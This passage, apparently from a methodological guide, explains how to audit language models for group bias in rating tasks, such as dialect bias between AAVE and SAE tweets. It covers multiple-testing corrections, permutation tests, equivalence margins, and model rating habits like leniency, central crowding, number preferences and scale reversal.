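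It doesn't account for the choice of prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the variation from prompt wording doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. An audit that uses one prompt on ten thousand tweets gives a precise answer only about that prompt. To make a broader claim, an auditor must repeat the audit with several wordings.

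### Sixty cells and one pattern

If a model treated the dialects identically and an auditor tested all 60 cells of a condition at the 0.05 level, about three would be significant by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0008 here. *Concordance Between Survey and Electronic Health Record Data* applied it to 23 McNemar tests, for a threshold of 0.002. Holm's method, which *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) applied to twelve tests, gives the same protection against false positives and can detect more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The auditor could also run one Stuart-Maxwell test per trait, which reduces the number of tests to twelve.

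Kondapally and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their level gaps, but the largest gaps are too big to be chance. With 2,019 independent pairs, the standard error of a gap is at most about 2.2 points, regardless of how erratic the model is or how many runs the counts combine. Any gap above about 7.5 points is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 60 cells. Their four side-by-side gaps are at least 10.7 points, even if the counts pool all three models. Their smallest single-rating gap, 769 ratings for incoherence at score 4, could be as small as 2.5 points, so it's unclear whether it is significant.

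The percentages of cells are harder to assess because the cells are not independent: scores on related traits tend to rise and fall together. On favourable traits in single rating, AAVE led in 10 of the 12 low-score cells. If the cells were independent and each group were equally likely to lead, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 0.039. If the 12 cells were instead six independent ones, each counted twice, the probability would be 0.22.

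Combining low and high scores makes the problem worse, because the cells are not independent. The gaps within a trait must sum to zero, and opposed traits largely duplicate each other. For politeness and rudeness, Kondapally and colleagues report correlations of −0.83 to −0.87, depending on the model and dialect. The expected dialect led in 40 of 48 cells. The chance of getting at least 40 heads in 48 independent coin flips is less than two in a million, but that probability doesn't apply to cells that depend on each other.

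A permutation test avoids the need to model these connections. For each pair, the auditor flips a coin and swaps the two dialect labels if it lands heads. All the ratings of a text move together, including every trait, every run and any refusals. The auditor then rebuilds the table and counts the cells in which the expected dialect leads. The auditor repeats this 10,000 times, and the p-value is the fraction of rounds with a count at least as high as the real one. Every shuffled table has gaps that sum to zero and the same overlap between traits as the real ratings, so the test accounts for both. For a single score, the procedure amounts to the coin flips in McNemar's test.

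The same rounds can provide a threshold for individual cells. In each round, the auditor divides every gap by its standard error and records the largest result, ignoring signs. A gap in the real data is significant if, scaled the same way, it exceeds the recorded result in 95 percent of the rounds. In side-by-side rating, the test can separate the effect of dialect from that of position only if the order of the two texts varies.

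### When a model is less consistent for one group

A significant permutation test shows that the labels matter, but the reason may be that the model rates one group more erratically. Kondapally and colleagues measured self-consistency over five runs of each prompt:

| Model | SAE | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.37–0.56 |
| "GPT-4.0-mini" | 0.17–0.39 for both dialects together | |
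| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.05–0.27 for both dialects together | |

The ranges cover the twelve traits. All three models were less consistent for AAVE. For determination, LLaMA-3.1-8B's consistency was 0.21 on SAE tweets and 0.05 on AAVE tweets. These figures are presumably the share of prompts on which all five runs agreed, since the average share of runs giving the most common score could not be below 0.2. If so, they exaggerate the difference in how often a single run gives the usual score. A model that gives its usual score in 73 percent of runs will give it in all five runs on about 21 percent of prompts, and one that gives it in 55 percent of runs will do so on about 5 percent.

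If a model scores one group's texts more consistently than another's, the groups will receive individual scores at different rates even when the typical score is the same. Suppose the usual score is 3 for every text. The model gives group A's texts a 3 in 80 percent of runs, a 2 in 10 percent and a 4 in 10 percent. For group B's texts, the shares from 1 to 5 are 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 percent. A then leads by 30 points at score 3, and B leads at every other score. A larger sample won't remove these gaps, because the underlying distributions differ.

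This kind of noise gives one group more ratings at both ends of the scale when typical scores are in the middle, but it can look like an ordinary bias when they are near an end. If the usual score for laziness is 1, an erratic rating can only be higher, so the group with noisier ratings will appear lazier. LLaMA-3.1-8B's average stupidity score for SAE tweets was 1.17 in side-by-side rating, which leaves almost no room for errors toward lower scores.

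One check is to compare the gaps from single runs with the gaps from each text's most common score over many runs. In the example above, nearly every text in both groups would get a 3, so the gaps would almost disappear. A real difference in typical judgement would remain. The dialect study's level gaps appear to count individual runs, so they include any effect of unequal consistency. But unequal consistency can't explain the whole pattern, because noise in the middle of the scale would give AAVE more high scores on favourable traits as well as more low ones, and SAE received more high scores in 11 of those 12 cells.

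### Unequal samples and pooled models

A gap with a narrow interval can still be false if the two groups' texts differ in quality. In Vohra and Ravikiran's faulty test of prompt wordings, the apparent penalty for Black names was 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.42. But under the original wording, the applications with Black names already averaged 2.96 and those with White names 3.39. On the same applications, the new wording changed the gap by −0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.06. The researchers then repeated the test, using each application equally often for both groups, and again found no effect.

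Pooling ratings from several models can also create a gap between groups that none of the models produced. Suppose one model gives 40 percent of texts a 5, another gives 10 percent a 5, and neither rates the groups differently. If group A has 1,000 ratings from the first model and 500 from the second, and group B has the reverse, 30 percent of A's pooled ratings are 5s, compared with 20 percent of B's. This imbalance can arise even if the auditor sent every text to every model, because a model may refuse to rate one group's texts more often than the other's.

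### Claiming that there is no gap

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the audit was too small. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that an audit would find significant with a given probability, usually 80 percent. It is about 2.8 times the standard error for a single test and about 4.2 times for one of 60 tests with a Bonferroni correction. The table assumes that exactly one of the two texts receives the score in 13 percent of pairs, as in the first example.

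| Matched pairs | Detectable gap, one test | Detectable gap, 60 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.1 points | 10.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 2,000 | 2.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 1.5 points |

To claim that any gap is negligible, the auditor first chooses the largest acceptable gap, called the equivalence margin. The data support the claim at the 0.05 level if the whole 90 percent interval lies within that margin. Suppose that in 66 of 1,000 pairs only A receives a 5, and in 64 only B does. The gap is 0.2 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.7 to +2.1. This supports a claim that the gap is below 3 points, but not that it is below 2. For a claim about the whole scale, the intervals for all five ratings must lie within the margin.

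The auditor should choose the margin before seeing the results, because it is easy to find one that fits afterwards. Vohra and Ravikiran took theirs from Lukk's earlier audit. For single hiring ratings, their margin was 0.090 points and their interval for the gap reached 0.084, so the gap narrowly qualified as smaller than the margin. Their 95 percent interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, just excluded zero before correction for multiple tests. The two results are compatible, since a gap can be real and still smaller than the margin. They acknowledge that their bounds don't include variation between repeated runs, which matters when the result is this close.

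They also tested whether their method could find a gap they had planted. When they planted a difference of 0.50 in the triage rankings, they recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the interval included zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds the opposite check by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. For level gaps, the auditor could have the model rate one group's texts twice and run the full analysis on the two sets of ratings.

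### What to report

A reader can check most of these problems if an audit publishes the following:

- each group's share at every score, in numbers as well as colours
- the number of valid ratings behind each share, and the number of separate texts or pairs that produced them
- the refusals for each group, and the number of pairs that lost one or both ratings
- an interval for every level gap, with the unit of resampling and any correction for multiple tests
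- all of these results for each model separately, before any pooled figures

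## How language models use rating scales

Two models with the same bias can produce different dominance patterns because models use rating scales differently. Some rarely give low scores, some give mostly middle scores, and some favour a particular number. These tendencies can determine which scores show a gap between groups, how large the gap is, and sometimes which group receives a given score more often.

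### The same bias under different habits

In the threshold model used to define an even bias, a habit that applies equally to both groups moves the thresholds between the scores but does not change the hidden judgements. The bias in that example doubled group A's odds of scoring above every cut-off. The table gives the level gaps, in percentage points, for the original model and three others with the same bias. The second row shows how often each model gives B's texts the scores 1 to 5.

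| Score | Original | Lenient | Severe | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's shares, in percent | 2, 8, 40, 45, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 11, 85 | 5, 45, 40, 8, 2 | 1, 9, 80, 9, 1 |
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −3.7 | −0.5 | −14.2 | −4.2 |
| 3 | −11.9 | −1.0 | +8.5 | −3.4 |
| 4 | +12.1 | −4.9 | +6.3 | +7.2 |
| 5 | +4.5 | +6.9 | +1.9 | +1.0 |

Group A receives a 4 more often than the other group in three of the models, but less often in the lenient one, where most of A's higher ratings have become 5s. A receives a 3 more often than the other group only in the severe model. An auditor who compared these frequencies could conclude that the models disagree about the groups, although their bias is identical.

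At both 1 and 5, the sign of the gap between A and B is the same across all four models. If the judgements about A stochastically dominate those about B, the share of judgements above any threshold is at least as large for A as for B. A therefore can't receive the lowest score a model uses more often than B, or the highest score less often. Where a model places its thresholds can change the sign of the gap in the middle of the scale, but at the ends it can change only the size.

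### Leniency and unused scores

Supervisors who rate employees on a five-point scale rarely use the bottom two categories. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, found the same pattern in GPT-5-mini's ratings. They asked the model to rate the 2024 performance of each S&P 500 chief executive in a separate prompt. On a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60 percent of the executives received the middle rating and almost none received the lowest.

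Rilke and Sliwka then told the model to give a 1 to the worst 20 percent of executives, a 2 to the next 20 percent and so on. It gave a 1 to 0.2 percent and a 2 to 3.4 percent. When it rated five executives in the same prompt, the share of 1s rose only to 0.8 percent.

GPT-5-mini gave these executives the top two ratings far more often than the bottom two. Nobody knows their true ranking, and a model with little information about most of them might reasonably avoid extreme ratings, but it would then avoid 5s as well as 1s. The model was also lenient when the right answer was known. Rilke and Sliwka had it write job applications at five set levels of quality and then rate them in separate prompts. With the general labels, most applications from the lowest level received a 2 or a 3.

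If a model never gives a 1, the level gap at 1 is zero, however differently it rates the groups otherwise. Texts it judges poor and texts it judges terrible both get a 2, so the table can't show that one group has more terrible ones.

A score that a model rarely gives causes a different problem, because its cell usually still shows one group ahead even though it rests on only a few ratings. If 0.2 percent of ratings are 1s, a group with 2,000 texts will receive about four of them. A lead of five to three could easily be due to chance, so an auditor who reports percentages of cells should set a minimum number of ratings in advance and exclude cells below it.

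### Crowding towards the middle

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models avoid both ends of a scale. It used the clock drawing test, in which a patient draws a clock face and a clinician scores it to screen for cognitive impairment. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 597 drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers chose about 100 drawings with each human score, so a rater that matched the human scores would have used all six almost equally often.

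GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans had scored 5. This pattern would not show up in an overall accuracy figure, because 92 percent of its scores were within one point of the human score. Gemini and Claude clustered their scores even more.

Some crowding towards the middle of the scale is unavoidable, since errors on a 0 can only go up and errors on a 5 can only go down. An image model trained on such drawings erred towards the middle on 25.6 percent of them, compared with 34.0 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 has an extra tendency to err towards the middle, but it explains only part of that 34.0 percent.

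The errors at the two ends of the scale may also have different causes. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 35 percent of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two of those that deserved a 1. It could evidently tell many of them apart, but tended not to give a 0. It gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4. This fits GPT-5 being unable to tell a 4 from a 5 at least as well as it fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5 can give 5s but tends not to.

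If a model is reluctant to use a score, the gap between groups at that score shrinks and much of it moves to the neighbouring score. In the cautious model above, for example, the gap at 5 is 1.0 point instead of 4.5. If the model can't distinguish two levels, a group difference that consists only of more 5s and fewer 4s disappears from the table. In either case, an auditor who looks for rare, damaging scores, such as a 5 for aggression, may find almost none and wrongly conclude that the model treats the groups alike.

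### Favourite numbers

A model may also favour a number because of the number itself. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the scores that five models gave to chatbot answers with human scores. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small favoured 4. We can't tell from these totals alone whether a model favours the digit itself or is simply lenient.

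In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) tried to measure models' preferences for particular numbers without giving them any text to rate. They asked five small open models for a random number within the range of the rating scale and recorded the probability of each answer. A model with no preference would give every number the same probability. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the highest numbers, Gemma the lowest and the highest, and Qwen and Mistral tended to prefer 1. The preferences changed with the range, and changed considerably when the prompt also described a rating task.

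Their correction makes each score less likely in proportion to how much the model overused it as a random number. In technical terms, they add

λ × [log U(y) − log P(y)]

to the model's raw value for score y. U(y) is the equal probability that each score would have without a preference, P(y) is the measured probability, and λ sets the strength of the correction. They chose λ using texts that humans had already scored.

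When the models rated how similar two sentences were, the correction raised Llama's rank correlation with human scores from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models started between 0.64 and 0.82 and gained much less. The correction hardly helped when the models rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Most of the models gave a 3 to most answers, while the most common human score was 4. But these models rarely chose 3 as a random number, so the correction made 3s even more likely. So the number a model most often chooses as a random number is not always the one it overuses in ratings.

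A model's preference for one score could change which group receives another score more often, though Asato and colleagues did not compare groups of people. In a hypothetical example, every text in group A has probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent for scores of 3, 4 and 5, and every text in group B has probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 percent. A leads at 4 and 5. If a preference for 5 triples its weight relative to the other scores, A's shares become 29, 29 and 43 percent, and B's become 55, 32 and 14 percent. B now leads at 4, and A's lead at 5 has grown from 15 points to 29.

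The effect is more serious if the model defaults to one score more often for one group. Suppose its judgements of both groups are spread evenly, with 20 percent at each of five scores, but it gives a 4 whenever it is uncertain. If it is uncertain about 10 percent of A's texts and 30 percent of B's, 28 percent of A's ratings are 4s, compared with 44 percent of B's. B leads by 16 percentage points at 4, trails by 4 percentage points at every other score and has an average rating 0.20 higher. All these gaps result from the difference in how often the model is uncertain, since its judgements of the two groups have the same distribution.

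This could matter for dialect, where the models were less consistent on AAVE tweets. But a tendency to give high numbers would raise AAVE's scores on both favourable and unfavourable traits, which is not the main pattern in the dialect study.

### Reversing the scale

Reversing the labels, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means poor, also separates a number from its meaning. An auditor then converts each reversed score s back to 6 − s. In the example of the unsure model, B's surplus would move from 4 to 2 after conversion, and B would average 0.20 points lower instead of higher. If the surplus reflected a real difference in judgement, it would stay at 4 after conversion.

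Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, compared normal and reversed scores from seven models that rated chatbot answers and summaries. They also repeated the normal prompt to measure how often each model changes its score when the prompt stays the same. On summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated its score 90 percent of the time, but its normal and reversed scores matched only 65 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86 and 82 percent. Normal and reversed scores matched less often than repeated scores in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and data set, although some of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

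Gemma-4-31B's normal and reversed scores for summaries matched 81 percent of the time, almost as often as GPT-5.4's. But Gemma repeated its own scores 98 percent of the time, so relative to each model's baseline, reversal affected Gemma's scores about four times as much as GPT-5.4's.

Kim and colleagues ranked the chatbots that wrote the answers, not demographic groups. On one data set, the top chatbot changed with the direction of the scale for two of the seven models. The direction could plausibly also change which group scores higher when the gap is small, but none of the studies cited here tested this.

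### Changing the range, the labels or the prompt

The numerical range can also affect ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, then converted all scores to a common range. They measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when the scores are identical. Agreement between a model's own ratings on the three scales averaged 0.95 across the models for toxicity but only 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers.

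Twelve graduate students rated 150 of the items on all three scales. Their agreement with the models was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale and 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale. The difference between the first two is small for a sample of 150 items, and the best scale varied with the task. Raters could use fractions, so the experiment tested the range of each scale, not the number of steps in it.

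With ten whole-number scores instead of five, each cell of the frequency table contains about half as many ratings, so the signs of more group differences will be due to chance. A longer scale can also split one cell into two with opposite signs. An auditor can merge neighbouring scores, but the merged table will match one from a shorter scale only if the model judges the same way on both scales. The results for open-ended answers suggest that it often doesn't. None of the studies cited here compared group gaps on scales of different lengths.

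Even cosmetic changes affect many individual scores. Li, Dou and colleagues listed the score descriptions in a different order or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. On one large data set, these changes altered 17 to 24 percent of GPT-4o's scores and 20 to 31 percent of DeepSeek-V3's. These figures include any scores that would have changed if the same prompt had been repeated. For most models the overall distribution of scores stayed similar, so large level gaps would probably keep their signs, but small ones might not.

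In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined ten models, three prompts and four scales into 120 designs. They used these designs to rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, and compared the results with human ratings. They also measured how often changing only the model, prompt or scale switched a design's ratings from too high on average to too low, or the reverse.

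| Feature changed | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 40% | 53% |
| Level of detail in the prompt | 38% | 45% |
| Model | 83% | 83% |

Most of the errors behind these reversals were small. On a 1-to-7 scale, the average error was 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so a small shift was often enough to change an error's sign. The reversals also concern the difference between a model and humans. A shift that raises both groups' ratings equally leaves the mean gap between the groups unchanged, although it can still change signs in the middle of the scale.

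The scale from −3 to 3 performed clearly worse than the others. On it, the models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average after conversion to the 1-to-7 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models treat 0 as neutral instead of as the midpoint between harmless and highly toxic. A harmless sentence rated 0 instead of −3 falls in the middle of the converted scale, which leaves less room to distinguish it from a mildly toxic one. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the error.

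### Severity that differs by model or language

Models that rank texts similarly can still differ greatly in how strictly they score them. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 219 points more than the strictest. That is equivalent to almost 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

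Differences in severity make pooled heat maps hard to read. If an auditor combines equal numbers of ratings from the lenient and severe models in the table at the start, the gaps of −4.9 and +6.3 points at score 4 average to +0.7, so the heat map shows almost no difference at a score where both models have a substantial gap.

Updating a model can also change how severely it rates. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found shifts of up to 133 points, or about half a point on a five-point scale. An auditor who rated one group's texts before an update and the other group's after it would find a large gap even if neither version was biased. Rating both texts in a pair at the same time, with the same version, avoids this.

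If a model rates some groups more severely than others, that difference is the bias an audit looks for. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports that four prompted models scored the same content 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale in some languages than in others. Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest-scoring languages, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which the researchers tested separately, also gave higher scores to languages with less training data.

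The instructions to these models were in the same language as the text, so part of the difference could come from how the score labels were worded in each language. The wording can't explain the whole difference, because reward models, which received no such instructions, showed a similar pattern.

Models also tended to give higher scores to text that was less predictable to them, although scores still differed by language after the researchers accounted for predictability. Unfamiliar writing does not always get higher scores, however. AAVE is probably less common than SAE in training data, and the models in the dialect study mostly rated it less favourably.

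### Does side-by-side rating stretch the scale?

GPT-5-mini spread its ratings more widely when Rilke and Sliwka put three or five people in one prompt instead of one. This suggests another explanation for the larger dialect gaps in side-by-side rating. The second text may lead a model to use more of the scale, which would enlarge all differences between texts, including those between dialects.

Suppose a model's hidden judgements follow a bell curve in each group, with averages of 3.1 for A and 2.9 for B and a standard deviation of 0.4 in both. The model rounds each judgement to the nearest whole score. Suppose also that rating texts together doubles every judgement's distance from 3. The averages become 3.2 and 2.8 and the standard deviation becomes 0.8, so the preference for A is as strong as before relative to the spread.

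| Score | D(s), rated separately | D(s), rated together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| 2 | −9.2 | −12.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | +9.2 | +12.8 |
| 5 | 0.0 | +3.5 |

The mean gap in the printed scores more than doubles, from 0.18 to 0.40 points. The gaps at individual rating levels grow by different amounts, and two appear at levels the model had almost never used. In the dialect study, the four count gaps that Kondapally and colleagues report for both conditions grew by factors of 1.6 to 4.2. This uneven growth is therefore compatible with stretching.

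The growth in Cohen's d is harder to explain by stretching. Stretching multiplies the average difference and its standard deviation by the same factor, so d doesn't change before rounding. Rounding hides a smaller share of the difference when the judgements are more spread out, so in this example the ordinary d of the printed scores rises 19 percent, from 0.39 to 0.47. DeepSeek-V3's average paired d rose 52 percent. The two versions of d aren't directly comparable, but stretching alone could produce such an increase only if rounding had a large effect.

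Some of it could have a different cause. When a model scores both texts in one answer, random influences on that answer may push both scores the same way and cancel in the difference. The differences would then vary less from pair to pair, which would raise d even if the average preference stayed the same.

Rilke and Sliwka's evidence for stretching also comes from a different model, GPT-5-mini, which was not in the dialect study, and from groups of three or five different people instead of pairs with matched content. Rating five at a time raised the executives' average by 0.21 points on the general scale but lowered the job applicants' by 0.27. For the applications, it also reduced the average distance from the intended quality level from 0.75 to about 0.51 points. A wider spread can therefore be more accurate, because rating people one at a time may have concealed differences that the model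 was able to detect.

Stretching can't turn an advantage for one group into a disadvantage, so if the reversal Lukk reported between single ratings and rankings is real, it needs another explanation.

Pairs from the same group would help to separate stretching from a stronger group preference. An auditor could pair each SAE tweet with a second SAE version that has the same content but careless spelling and punctuation, and do the same for AAVE. The model would rate these control pairs separately and side by side, as with the dialect pairs. If a control gap grows from 0.4 points when rated separately to 0.6 side by side, stretching alone should also widen a dialect gap of 0.4 points to about 0.6. If the dialect gap grows to 1.0 instead, that would indicate that the comparison adds something specific to dialect.

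The control pairs need to start with gaps about as large as the dialect gaps, because a gap of zero stays zero when doubled. If the auditor selects pairs for their large gaps, some of those gaps will be large only by chance and will shrink on the next run. The auditor can avoid this by selecting pairs with one set of runs and measuring them with another.

A stretched gap still affects people. In the example, the gap in the share rated 4 or 5 grows from 9 to 16 percentage points. The ratio of B's selection rate to A's also rises, from 42 to 54 percent, because the model now gives more high scores to both groups. The outcome is therefore more unequal when measured by the difference in rates, but less unequal when measured by their ratio.

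### Reducing the effect of rating habits

Labelled anchors are examples or descriptions that show a model what each score means. Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored clock drawings to GPT-5's prompt, five for each score. Its accuracy on drawings that deserved a 5 rose from 22 to 52 percent, but on those that deserved a 0 it rose only from 35 to 41 percent.

Information about the whole population can also help. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to sort workers on a typing task into fifths, and gave it each worker's result on one page, along with the average and spread for all workers. The ratings were no longer lenient or crowded together, even when each prompt covered only one worker. Auditors rarely have population averages and spreads for qualities like intelligence or politeness.

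Anchors require human effort and make every prompt longer. They can also introduce new scoring biases. When Li, Dou and colleagues included one reference answer with a score between 1 and 4, several models tended to give other answers a similar score, whereas a reference answer with a 5 improved agreement with humans. In a dialect audit, if all the anchors are in SAE, every AAVE text differs in dialect from every example, so an auditor should include anchors in both dialects at each score.

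Human-scored texts can also be used to correct a model's severity after it has rated the texts. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that this kind of correction can remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that wrongly fell below a pass mark dropped from 56 to 10 percent. Shifting both groups' scores by the same amount doesn't change the gap between their means, but it can make the results at a cut-off more realistic.

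Reversing the scale requires no new texts or human ratings, but it doubles the number of prompts. Kim and colleagues averaged the normal scores with the converted scores from the reversed scale, which raised agreement with individual human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, mostly by small amounts. An auditor should also publish the two frequency tables separately, because averaging hides whether a gap between groups depended on the number or its meaning.

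Each additional scale length requires another full set of prompts. It also gives the auditor more results to choose from, so the auditor should pick one main scale at the start. The others can then be used to check whether the same group still leads at roughly equivalent cut-offs.

Same-group controls need new texts as well as new prompts. Adding one control pair for every dialect pair doubles the number of pairs in an audit. Adding controls for only a random subset of the dialect pairs takes less work, but gives a less precise estimate of how much side-by-side rating spreads out the ratings.

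Auditors who already run each prompt several times can use some of those runs to test a reversed scale. With 2,019 pairs, five identical side-by-side runs take 10,095 prompts per model. Two runs with the normal scale and two with the reversed one take 8,076, and still show how often the model changes its score on an identical prompt.
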